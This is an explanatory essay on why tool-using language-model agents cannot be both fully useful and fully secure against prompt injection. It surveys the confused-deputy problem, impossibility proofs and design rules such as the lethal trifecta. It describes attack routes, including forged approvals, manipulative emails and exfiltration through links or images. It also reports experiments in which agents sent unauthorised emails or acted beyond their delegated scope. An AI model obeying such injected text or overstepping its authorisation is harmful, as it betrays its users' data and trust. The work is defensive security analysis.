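# Why language models with tool access cannot be both fully useful and fully secure

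## Tool access, prompt injection and the meaning of a security guarantee

A large language model is a program that takes a text and produces a likely continuation of it. Developers let it act on the world by connecting it to other software, so that certain outputs trigger a mailbox search, run a script or send a message. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines this combination in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

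An agent is useful because the text it reads can change what it does. Some of that text comes from strangers, who may want the agent to do something its user would not want. Researchers disagree about how much usefulness a developer has to give up to stop strangers from steering the agent this way, and about whether anyone can stop them completely. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what "secure" means.

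### The agent loop

*How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes tool use as a loop. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs and outputs. The model makes a structured request for one of them, called a tool call. Other software, not the model, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. A permission is the right to make a given tool call.

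Suppose an assistant can read an inbox, look up a calendar and send replies, and its user asks it to answer everyone who wants to meet this week. The software around the model combines the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator, who runs the service), the tool descriptions and the user's request into one text. The model first outputs a call to read the inbox, and the software appends the new messages to the text. The model then outputs a calendar lookup for Thursday, and the software appends the result. Next, the model outputs a call to send a reply, including the recipient and body. By this point the text contains sentences from the operator, the user, two colleagues and perhaps a stranger, and the model generates the call to send as a continuation of all of it.

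Developers mark the source of each segment with role tags, such as system, user and tool, and train models to give system text the most authority and tool output the least. But the tags sit in the same stream as the text they label, and the model has to learn to respect them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far a model does so. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The style of the text affected the classifier's scores more than the tags did: text from the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with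 the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags.

That result comes from one small model and one conversation, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others, and the measure also predicts whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the share that succeeded rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. Role tags probably make an agent more likely to treat an email as an email, but they don't guarantee it.

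### Why incoming mail has to matter

Preventing mail from influencing the assistant's actions at all would block prompt injection by email, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing its job. To schedule a meeting with a colleague, for example, the assistant has to act on the request and the proposed time in her email.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give a harder case in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Someone emails to ask for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email reads the same whether the approval is real or invented. If it is real, the user wants the assistant to act on it, but a defence that stops the assistant from relying on any outside text would make it ignore the approval. If it is invented, acting on it causes the harm the defence was meant to prevent.

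How much an email can influence an agent matters for almost every defence. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise the latest email from Alice and draft a reply. The agent can fix all the steps (finding the message, summarising it and writing a draft) before it opens anything. Alice's email then affects what the summary and draft say, but it cannot add a step. If the user instead asks the agent to deal with whatever the email requires, the email determines the steps. Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents often need to let what they encounter change their steps, if only because tools fail and the agent has to find another way. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is asked to summarise a software bug report,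 discovers that the bug depends on another one, and summarises both, which the user didn't ask for but would welcome.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator may have written. For the inbox assistant, this includes nearly every email in the inbox, since anyone who knows the address can send one. Prompt injection is untrusted content that makes the agent act against its user's or operator's wishes. Willison (2022) coined the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside showed that text submitted for translation could override the instruction to translate it.

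People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model past its own rules. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss the problem as an embarrassment for the model's vendor. The attack does not have to look like a command. A false claim that somebody has already approved a payment can have the same effect, and a filter that searches for commands would miss it.

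The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the administrators gave it a licence to write there. A user running the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

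No part of the system had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both its user and its own licence, but could not indicate which it was using. Hardy considers the obvious patches and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into the system directory, but some users have good reason to put output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files in the directory are sensitive too. Hardy's solution is to replace file names with keys, each of which identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler holds a key to the statistics file, and the user supplies a key for the debugging output. A user without a key to the billing file therefore cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

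The inbox assistant is a deputy in this sense because it holds the user's permission to send mail and acts on text from strangers. But Hardy's remedy relies on the compiler handling the user's file name and the built-in one in separate lines of code, so that a programmer can attach a different key to each. A model produces its call to send from the entire stream at once, and nobody can tell which part of the call came from the stranger. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, whose operators can reduce the risk but not remove it.

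His argument is about the model, but the software around the model can still keep authorities separate. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger has no right to send mail in the user's name, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't have it either. This restores something close to Hardy's keys, but it also stops the assistant from replying to the email, which was the point of having it.

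### What parameterised queries do, and why models have no equivalent

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless programmer builds a query by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever a visitor typed into the username box. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the username early and add a command, which the database then runs.

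Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately. The database then treats the username only as a value, whatever characters it contains. This defence doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it works however clever they are. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults.

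Willison hoped in 2022 for the same arrangement in language models, with one parameter for instructions and others for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 variant already took separate instruction and input fields, and that attacks through the input field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. The fields were separate only at the interface, and the model still predicted the next token from everything it had received.

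A second difficulty is that data could mislead even a model that never followed instructions found in it. A database can process a username just by comparing it with other strings, but an assistant has to interpret an email because what it should do depends on what the email means. Christodorescu and colleagues expect that reliably separating instructions from data would stop a large share of prompt injections but not all of them, since the outputs of a model that acts on data must reflect that data. An attacker who cannot give the model instructions can still supply a wrong address or a misleading example.

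This is a judgement about current architectures, not a proof, and some narrow tasks do allow a defence quite like a parameterised query. If the software accepts only a yes or no from the model on whether an email asks for a meeting, a hostile email can only cause a wrong answer.

### Enforced and perceived security

Suppose the operator of the inbox assistant wants to stop private mail from going to outsiders. The operator could write "never email strangers" in the system prompt, or configure the mail server to refuse any message from the assistant to a recipient who is not on a list. Both usually have the same effect. But the prompt provides only perceived security, meaning that people believe they are protected when the protection depends on a model or a person behaving well. The server provides enforced security, a limit imposed by software outside the model that holds whatever the model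 outputs.

An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows that the same system prompt can give very different levels of protection with different models. Their email assistant's prompt allowed it to send mail only when appropriate, for example when the user had authorised it. The user asked only for a summary. Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B sent an email anyway in 49.8% of cases, and in 54.0% when the incoming message claimed some prior authorisation. A version of the model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection did worse, at 85.1% and 88.2%. With the same system prompt and unaltered emails from the same collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an email in only 0.67% of cases.

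A figure like 0.67% is useful, and it may be all an operator needs for everyday mail, but it is a much weaker guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, and point out that attackers will look for the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attackers do better than this because they learn from their failures.

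The server's rule does not stop an embarrassing reply to a colleague on the list, and it blocks replies to customers writing for the first time. It is enforced only if the assistant cannot edit the list.

### What a guarantee must state

A claim that an agent is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker, the assets, the trusted parts and the property that holds. The vocabulary comes from operating systems. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trusted computing base, which is the set of components that must work correctly even under attack. It includes a monitor that checks each request from the untrusted components against a policy. For an agent, a runtime monitor is trusted software that intercepts every tool call and can deny it.

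For the inbox assistant with the mail-server rule, the four parts might be as follows. The attacker knows the rule and can send any number of emails with any content, but cannot log in to the server or change the system prompt. Xiang and colleagues similarly trust the system prompt and the user's request, and assume the attacker controls part of the environment. The assets are the contents of the mailbox and the calendar, which are exposed because the assistant can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The trusted parts are the server, the list and the software that carries tool calls between them and the model, but not the model itself. The property is that, for every possible inbox and every possible model output, the assistant sends messages only to addresses on the list.

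Because the guarantee covers "every possible model output", it needs no assumption about how the model behaves, but it is limited to properties that software can check. Software can check whether an address is on a list, but not whether the user would have wanted the message sent. That takes a model or a person to judge, and the guarantee then depends on trusting that judge. Christodorescu and colleagues see this as the central difficulty. Cryptographers base their proofs on a stated assumption, such as the hardness of factoring large numbers, and it is unclear what the corresponding assumption about a language model would be. They call building provable defences on such a base challenging and "perhaps impossible".

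A guarantee also covers only the system that somebody analysed. If the operator later lets the assistant create calendar invitations, and the calendar service sends them without using the mail server, private text can leave the mailbox in an invitation even though the guarantee still holds for the original system.

### Two forms of the claim

The claim that useful agents cannot be secure has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form says that, for any useful permission an agent has, some untrusted content can turn that permission against the user, whatever the defence. The weak form says that, for at least one task people want done, every defence that stops all the attacks also stops some of the legitimate work.

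Taken literally, the strong form may be false, because a single counterexample defeats it. A user might dictate a message and a recipient, and the software might send the message before the agent has opened any mail. The permission would then be useful, and no email could have influenced its use. A defender of the strong form would have to restrict it to permissions that the agent uses after reading untrusted content, and the claim would then depend on what counts as misuse. Under the mail-server rule, an attacker may still cause the agent to send a pointless reply to a colleague, so the rule holds if misuse means only disclosure to outsiders, but fails if it includes any unwanted message.

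Experiments cannot establish the strong form of the claim, because it covers defences that nobody has built yet. A proof about one design can refute it, if the design leaves the agent a useful permission and the proof establishes a property that users care about. Adaptive attacks, which testers revise to beat a particular defence, can show that the defence fails, but if testers find no successful attack, a better attacker might still succeed. Incidents show that people do misuse agents' permissions in practice, but an incident at a company that relied on its model's good behaviour is weak evidence about how well limits enforced outside the model work.

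For the weak form, benchmarks measure the loss by comparing utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, with and without a defence. A better design might avoid a drop seen under one defence, and a drop appears only if the tasks are hard enough. Xiang and colleagues warn that existing benchmarks can create "a false sense of both utility and security" because few of their tasks require a change of plan and their attacks are fixed in advance. Studies of human approval test the most popular way to avoid the trade-off, which is to ask the user in doubtful cases. Asking helps only if people notice the bad requests, and the time they spend checking also makes the agent less useful.

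Impossibility arguments bear most directly on the weak form, since they try to cover every defence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that if an agent receives the same information when an action is appropriate as when an attacker has staged the situation, no policy can act correctly in both cases. They say the theorem does not show that every deployment has such a pair of cases. A trusted check, such as a reliable record of what the department head approved, would give the agent different information in each case.

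## Impossibility arguments and the assumptions they need

On 8 December 2025, David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that it was "very possible" that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in its Atlas browser, said that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams and social engineering.

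The advice that came with these statements partly supports the weak form of the claim. David C tells organisations that a system may be a poor use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and he warns them about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. OpenAI's advice makes the agent safer but also limits what it does for users. The company asks them to give the agent narrow tasks instead of telling it to review their mail and do whatever is needed, and to keep it logged out of sites where it doesn't need an account.

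Both statements are forecasts. David C reasons from how models process text. OpenAI reasons largely from attacking its own agent, using an automated attacker that found strategies its human testers had missed. It describes deterministic guarantees only as "challenging". A forecast that nobody will find a complete defence is weaker than a proof that none exists. Researchers have also published proofs, but these are much narrower than the forecasts.

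### One email, two states of the world

The most relevant proof is by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who used the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that mentions the department head's approval. Their formal version starts with an agent that can check claims within a limited budget. After its checks, the agent has an observation, written O(w) when the true state of the world is w, made up of the evidence it verified and the information it could not verify. The observation includes the conversation so far, the agent's memory and every tool result, so the agent has nothing else to consult when it decides whether to act.

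In each state w, each action a is either appropriate or not, whether or not the agent can tell. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes the action after each possible observation. This probability can be 0, 1 or anything in between, so the agent may choose at random.

The argument compares two states. In the first, w⁺, the department head approved the refund, and paying it is right. In the second, w⁻, nobody approved anything and an attacker wrote the email, so paying is wrong. The attacker must have been able to write the email with the access he has, and nothing the agent verified may contradict it. The agent's observation must be the same in both states (O(w⁺) = O(w⁻)).

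The policy depends only on the observation, so the agent pays with the same probability in both states. Call that probability q. In w⁻ the attack succeeds with probability q, and in w⁺ the agent wrongly blocks a legitimate refund with probability 1 − q. The two errors therefore always add up to one:

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = q + (1 − q) = 1

At least one of the two probabilities must be a half or more. An agent that never randomises is certain to get one of the two cases wrong.

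The proof would also hold for a human secretary who received the same email and had the same means of checking it, because it assumes nothing specific to language models. No improvement in training or architecture can separate two cases that look the same, so the result is hard to avoid. For the same reason, the theorem cannot explain why an agent would do worse than a careful secretary.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add a corollary about the choice of checks. If every set of checks the operator could install leaves at least one such pair of states for at least one action, the operator faces the trade-off whichever set he installs, and his choice determines where it arises.

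### What the trade-off costs in numbers

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 claims of approval that it cannot verify, and 10 of them are forgeries. If it acts on 95% of the claims (q = 0.95), it carries out an average of 9.5 forged requests and 940.5 genuine ones. If it acts on 5%, it carries out an average of 0.5 forged requests, but only 49.5 of the 990 genuine ones.

If the agent has a check that correctly settles 80% of both the forged and the genuine claims, it handles 800 claims without error, and the theorem applies only to the other 200, of which 2 are forgeries. A cleverer attacker would learn which claims the check covers and forge only claims it doesn't cover. The check would then settle 792 genuine claims and no forged ones.

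| Situation | q for unverified claims | Forged requests carried out | Genuine requests carried out | Genuine requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.95 | 9.5 | 940.5 | 49.5 |
| No check | 0.05 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 940.5 |
| Check settles 80% of all claims | 0.95 | 1.9 | 980.1 | 9.9 |
| Check settles 80% of all claims | 0.05 | 0.1 | 801.9 | 188.1 |
| Attacker avoids the check | 0.95 | 9.5 | 980.1 | 9.9 |
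| Attacker avoids the check | 0.05 | 0.5 | 801.9 | 188.1 |

The last two rows matter most. An attacker who avoids the check gets as many forgeries through as before, so the check directly stops none of them. But the agent can now be cautious while blocking far fewer genuine requests (188.1 instead of 940.5 at q = 0.05). The check may therefore make a strict policy practical for an operator who could not have used one before.

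The best q, which the theorem does not determine, depends on the harm H from acting on a forged request and the harm B from blocking a genuine one. With no check, the expected total harm is 10qH + 990(1 − q)B. This is linear in q, so it is always lowest at q = 0 or q = 1, and acting at random never helps. The agent should act if H is less than 99 times B. On this basis, it might reasonably confirm meetings but refuse to pay invoices. This threshold falls if attackers notice that the agent always acts and send more forgeries. With 500 forgeries in the 1,000 claims, the agent should act only if H is less than B.

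In the theorem's terms, the mail-server rule from the previous section sets q to zero for every message to an address that is not on the list. No attacker can then get private mail sent to an outsider by that route, but every new customer has to wait for a reply. The theorem therefore allows complete security for a stated property, and it can be used to work out how much usefulness the operator loses in the ambiguous cases.

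### Whether such pairs exist

The theorem applies only where such a pair exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian now describe it more carefully. They called it an "impossibility result" in their May 2026 abstract and an "impossibility argument" in the November 2026 abstract, even though the November version added the formal proof. The later wording is better because, while identical observations indisputably make error unavoidable, how often the observations are identical is still an open question.

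Their reason for thinking this happens often comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate, so no information is private or public in itself. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which people may pass it on. For example, a clinic may send a patient's test results to a specialist with the patient's consent, but sending the same results to the patient's employer would break the norm.

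Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this from information to actions. When a colleague emails the inbox assistant to ask for a file, the assistant has to work out who is really asking, who will get the file, whose interests the transfer affects, exactly what would be sent, and whether its user has authorised that. An attacker can lie about any of these five things in a way that would make the action right if the lie were true. For instance, the attacker can forge the sender or invent a policy that permits the transfer.

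An attacker can also leave all five unchanged and manipulate the agent's judgement of whether the action is legitimate. In one of their examples, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take the account elsewhere. Confirming the meeting serves the user if this is true, but an attacker may have invented the story to convince the agent that confirming is in the user's interest.

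Checks can block one of these two routes more easily than the other. A cryptographic signature can verify who sent a message, and an expenses system can show whether the department head approved a refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept both kinds of remedy, along with asking the user, but object that each check covers only some claims and an attacker can keep inventing new ones. The objection is strongest for claims like the one about the impatient client, because few companies keep records that would confirm or refute them. It is weakest for routine transactions, because the relevant facts are already in a database that the agent only needs permission to read. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that the ambiguity will become more common as agents grow more autonomous. Testing this would require counting how many real requests depend on facts that nobody can check in time.

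Many of the errors that agents make today are avoidable, and some of the evidence comes from the same work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email made two requests. The agent's user had authorised the first, an internal task such as creating a ticket, but not the second, which was to write to somebody outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

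The three models had the same information and completed the authorised task at nearly the same rate, but their error rates were very different. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore achieved its lower error rate by distinguishing the two requests better. If they had been indistinguishable, it could have lowered that rate only by blocking legitimate work too.

A second experiment tested whether agents can work out the limits of a loosely worded delegation. In each of 300 scenarios, the user let the agent handle one kind of request from a particular sender, without saying what was excluded, and the sender eventually asked for something outside that scope. When the agents had seen no earlier requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 32.2% and GPT-5.4 in 36.2%. After a history of ordinary requests within the scope, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%, respectively. The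 history gave the agents evidence about what the user had meant, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who controls the early requests can shape what later looks normal.

The forged messages in their most successful attacks pretended to quote the user, but even these do not clearly fall under the theorem, because an agent with access to the user's sent mail could look for the original. The theorem sets a minimum error rate for truly ambiguous cases, and current agents have error rates well above it.

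### The Defense Trilemma

The refund example depends on facts outside the email. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) give a second proof, which they claim reveals an obstacle in the geometry of prompts themselves. They consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. An ideal wrapper would make dangerous prompts harmless and leave the rest alone. They prove that no wrapper can have three properties at once.

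Each prompt x has a score f(x) for how badly the model misbehaves in response. A prompt is safe if its score is below a fixed threshold τ and unsafe if its score is above τ. The wrapper D rewrites x as D(x). It is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites, utility-preserving if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and complete if every rewritten prompt scores strictly below τ.

In the simplest case, prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper has to leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and every other prompt below 0.5 unchanged, because they are all safe. Since the wrapper is continuous, it cannot jump at 0.5, so it has to leave 0.5 unchanged as well. Its output there is still 0.5, which is not strictly below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete.

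The general proof follows the same route in four steps:

1. The prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged form a closed set, which means that the set contains its own edge. (This needs a mild technical condition, that any two distinct prompts can be separated by neighbourhoods.)
2. Every safe prompt is in that set, so the edge of the safe region is in it too.
3. The safe region does not contain its own edge. It is defined by scores strictly below τ, and if the space of prompts is connected, in one piece, such a region must have an edge somewhere outside itself.
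4. A prompt on that edge has a score of exactly τ, and the wrapper leaves it unchanged.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the conclusion follows from the assumptions. But Lean cannot check whether the assumptions describe language models.

The conclusion is also narrower than the name suggests. The basic theorem guarantees only a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold, which Bhatt and colleagues do not define as unsafe. On the line from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5, a wrapper could leave every prompt up to 0.5 unchanged and turn every higher one into 0.5. This wrapper is continuous, preserves all the safe prompts and lets nothing above the threshold through. It is incomplete only because completeness requires scores strictly below 0.5. If even a score of 0.5 does harm, the operator can set the wrapper's threshold at 0.49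 and give up the prompts in between. Bhatt and colleagues similarly advise placing the threshold where borderline behaviour is benign, such as a polite refusal, so that the theorem still holds but the prompt it guarantees is harmless.

A stronger theorem shows that some prompts remain strictly unsafe, but it needs a further condition, G > ℓ(K + 1). Here G is how steeply the score rises at the boundary, K is how far the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is how fast the score changes along the path from a prompt to its rewrite. The condition holds when the score rises sharply in one direction and the wrapper moves prompts in another, where the score barely changes. In the example on the line, all three quantities equal 1, so the condition fails because 1 is less than 2. The theorem therefore does not apply, which is consistent with the fact that the wrapper in that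 example lets nothing unsafe through.

Prompts are also discrete: each is a finite string of tokens, with no prompt halfway between two neighbouring strings. A wrapper can treat neighbouring strings differently, as ordinary software routinely does, but the theorem's assumptions exclude such jumps. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of measured scores extends to a continuous function on a connected space, and that their theorem holds for every such extension. But the threshold-level point in that space may not correspond to any string an attacker could send.

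They also prove a version for finite sets, which needs no continuity. In this version, a wrapper that is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged must map two different prompts to the same result. If the wrapper turns an attack u into a safe prompt s, it must also leave s as s, so u and s both become s. This is a drawback, because the model's input no longer shows that there was an attack, and any logging has to happen before the rewrite. But it does not breach security, so for finite sets a wrapper can stop every attack without altering any safe prompt.

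Their own measurements illustrate this. They mapped the behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid with two axes, one for how indirectly a prompt asks for unsafe content and one for how much it appeals to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. Six of the defences they tried moved cells across the grid by up to a set number of steps. A limit of one step left 55 cells unsafe, limits of two, three and five steps left 47, 29 and 3, and limits of eight and twelve left none. The theorem does not rule out this result, because these defences are discontinuous.

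The stronger theorem did pass a test on the same grid, correctly predicting that 3 particular cells would stay unsafe under a smooth defence. But Bhatt and colleagues had built that defence to move cells almost at right angles to the direction in which danger falls, and it left 68 cells unsafe in total. None of the defences rewrote actual text, and the prompts were attempts to obtain unsafe content, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection.

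Bhatt and colleagues say their theorems do not cover safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists and other discontinuous defences, filters on the model's output, human review, or systems that may reject a prompt instead of rewriting it. The theorems also don't cover a runtime monitor, because it acts on tool calls. They extend the theorem to a chain of tools, but only if the whole chain returns every safe prompt unchanged, and an agent whose tools did that would do no useful work.

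The framework also leaves out the problem that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian identified. It gives each prompt a single score, which assumes that the text alone determines whether the prompt is dangerous. No single score fits the refund email, because its danger depends on whether the approval is real.

### Whether a permission can leak

An older result is more relevant to agents that can change permissions. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can determine, for every system of permissions, whether a given right could ever reach somebody who should not have it.

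Their model represents access rights as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something they might use, and each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". A finite set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights or creates or destroys rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not have it before.

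The proof shows that such a table can act as a computer. New rows serve as memory, the commands carry out the steps of a program, and the right in question appears only if the program halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. An algorithm that could detect every leak would also solve Turing's problem, so none exists.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found that an algorithm can always settle the question for simpler systems in which each command performs only one operation, or in which no command creates rows or columns. In the second case, the table has only finitely many possible states, though searching them may take impractically long.

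The mail-server rule is simpler still, because nothing the assistant does can change the list of addresses. An agent that can share folders, install extensions and start other agents with their own permissions is nearer to the general case, and its operator may have no reliable way to determine where a permission could end up. The operator can keep the rules for changing permissions simple, or use a checker that rejects any arrangement it cannot prove safe. Both options protect the permission but rule out some harmless arrangements that users might want. The weak form predicts this kind of loss, although the theorem does not address how useful those arrangements would be.

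### Gödel's theorem and finite guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the broadest impossibility claim, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). He argues that no finite set of guardrails can enforce a policy on what people may ask an AI system. He counts almost any safeguard as a guardrail, from prompt filters to approval steps for actions, and says the result covers every architecture, present or future.

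Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. He uses a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that concerns the length of computer programs. The statements in question have the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have length n or less and each outputs at most one prompt.

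A program could search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it finds a prompt x for which a checker accepts the statement, and then output x. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store the number n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. If it ever finished, it would be a short program that outputs x, and the statement the checker had just accepted would be false. So it never finishes, and the checker cannot verify any of these true statements.

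That much is sound if the checker accepts only true statements and the program can list the forbidden prompts. Vassilev's further conclusion, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that produce a prompt, whereas a guardrail only has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden.

Chaitin's theorem can apply to a policy that no prompt can evade. Suppose an organisation blocks every prompt that contains the word "invoice". There are infinitely many such prompts, and a one-line program recognises all of them without error, so none evades the rule. The theorem still applies, and there are still facts about the program length of these prompts that no checker can prove. The proof even depends on software being able to identify the forbidden prompts, because its search program has to go through them one by one.

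Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can produce all the forbidden prompts, so the statement about program length is false. He counts the checker's failure to verify that statement as satisfying the theorem, but a correct checker should not verify a false statement.

Vassilev's informal argument is better. People care about the meaning of a request, and meaning is ambiguous. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. David C similarly warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. These are good reasons to doubt filters that judge meaning, but they don't apply to a rule such as the list of permitted addresses, which software can apply without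 understanding the message. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their rules, and notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts.

The table sets the four results against the strong and weak forms of the claim.

| Result | Assumptions | What escapes it | Form of the claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian: wrongful action and wrongful blocking add up to one | The agent has the same information when the action is right and when an attacker has staged the situation | Checks that tell the two situations apart; deployments with no such pair | Weak, wherever such a pair exists |
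| Bhatt and colleagues: no wrapper is continuous, utility-preserving and complete | A connected space of prompts, one score per prompt, and a defence that only rewrites prompts | Rejection, blocklists, output filters, safety training, new architectures, human review, monitors on tool calls | Weak, for one class of defence and in its basic form only at the threshold |
| Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman: no algorithm can detect every possible leak of a permission | Commands that can combine several operations and create new users, programs or objects | Fixed permissions, simpler commands, checkers that reject whatever they cannot prove safe | Neither directly; weak if a task needs permission rules this general |
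| Vassilev: every checker leaves some truths unverified | The checker has to prove statements about the length of programs | Any rule that software can apply exactly, such as a list of permitted addresses | Neither |

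## Proofs about withdrawing tools and requiring approval

The mail-server rule limits one permission. An operator also has to decide which permissions an agent may hold together, and which it should lose after reading something a stranger wrote. Developers mostly make these decisions using informal rules. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey gives machine-checked proofs of when one such rule, the fence, stops an agent from leaking data.

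### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Removing any one element of Willison's lethal trifecta prevents data theft by prompt injection, because the attack needs untrusted content to carry the instruction, access to private data, and an outgoing channel to send that data to the attacker.

The outgoing channel is the hardest to rule out. Willison points out that data can leave through any tool that can make a web request, an image that loads automatically, or a link that the user clicks. He lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which researchers showed this kind of theft in commercial products. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing route. These fixes don't protect users who combine tools from several suppliers, because no single vendor controls the combination.

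Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs (A), it can access sensitive systems or private data (B), and it changes state or communicates externally (C). An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable check. The table applies the rule to an email assistant.

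| Property removed | Meta's version of the assistant | What this prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail only from trusted senders | A stranger's text reaching the model | Mail from a trusted sender whose account an attacker has taken over |
| B: private data | Runs without any sensitive data or systems | Theft of private data | Unwanted messages and changes |
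| C: state changes and external communication | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Delivery of private data to the attacker | False summaries, and careless approval |

The second row is the weakest. In *New prompt injection papers*, a November 2025 post, Willison objected to Meta's diagram marking the combination of A and C as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and calls it a supplement to established security principles.

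Meta also allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session, as long as the change is one-way. For example, an agent can search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This security is perceived rather than enforced if it relies on the model to stop communicating.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

One of those established principles is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Login credentials often grant much more. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. An assistant that has to read one message rarely needs access to the whole mailbox, let alone permission to delete mail.

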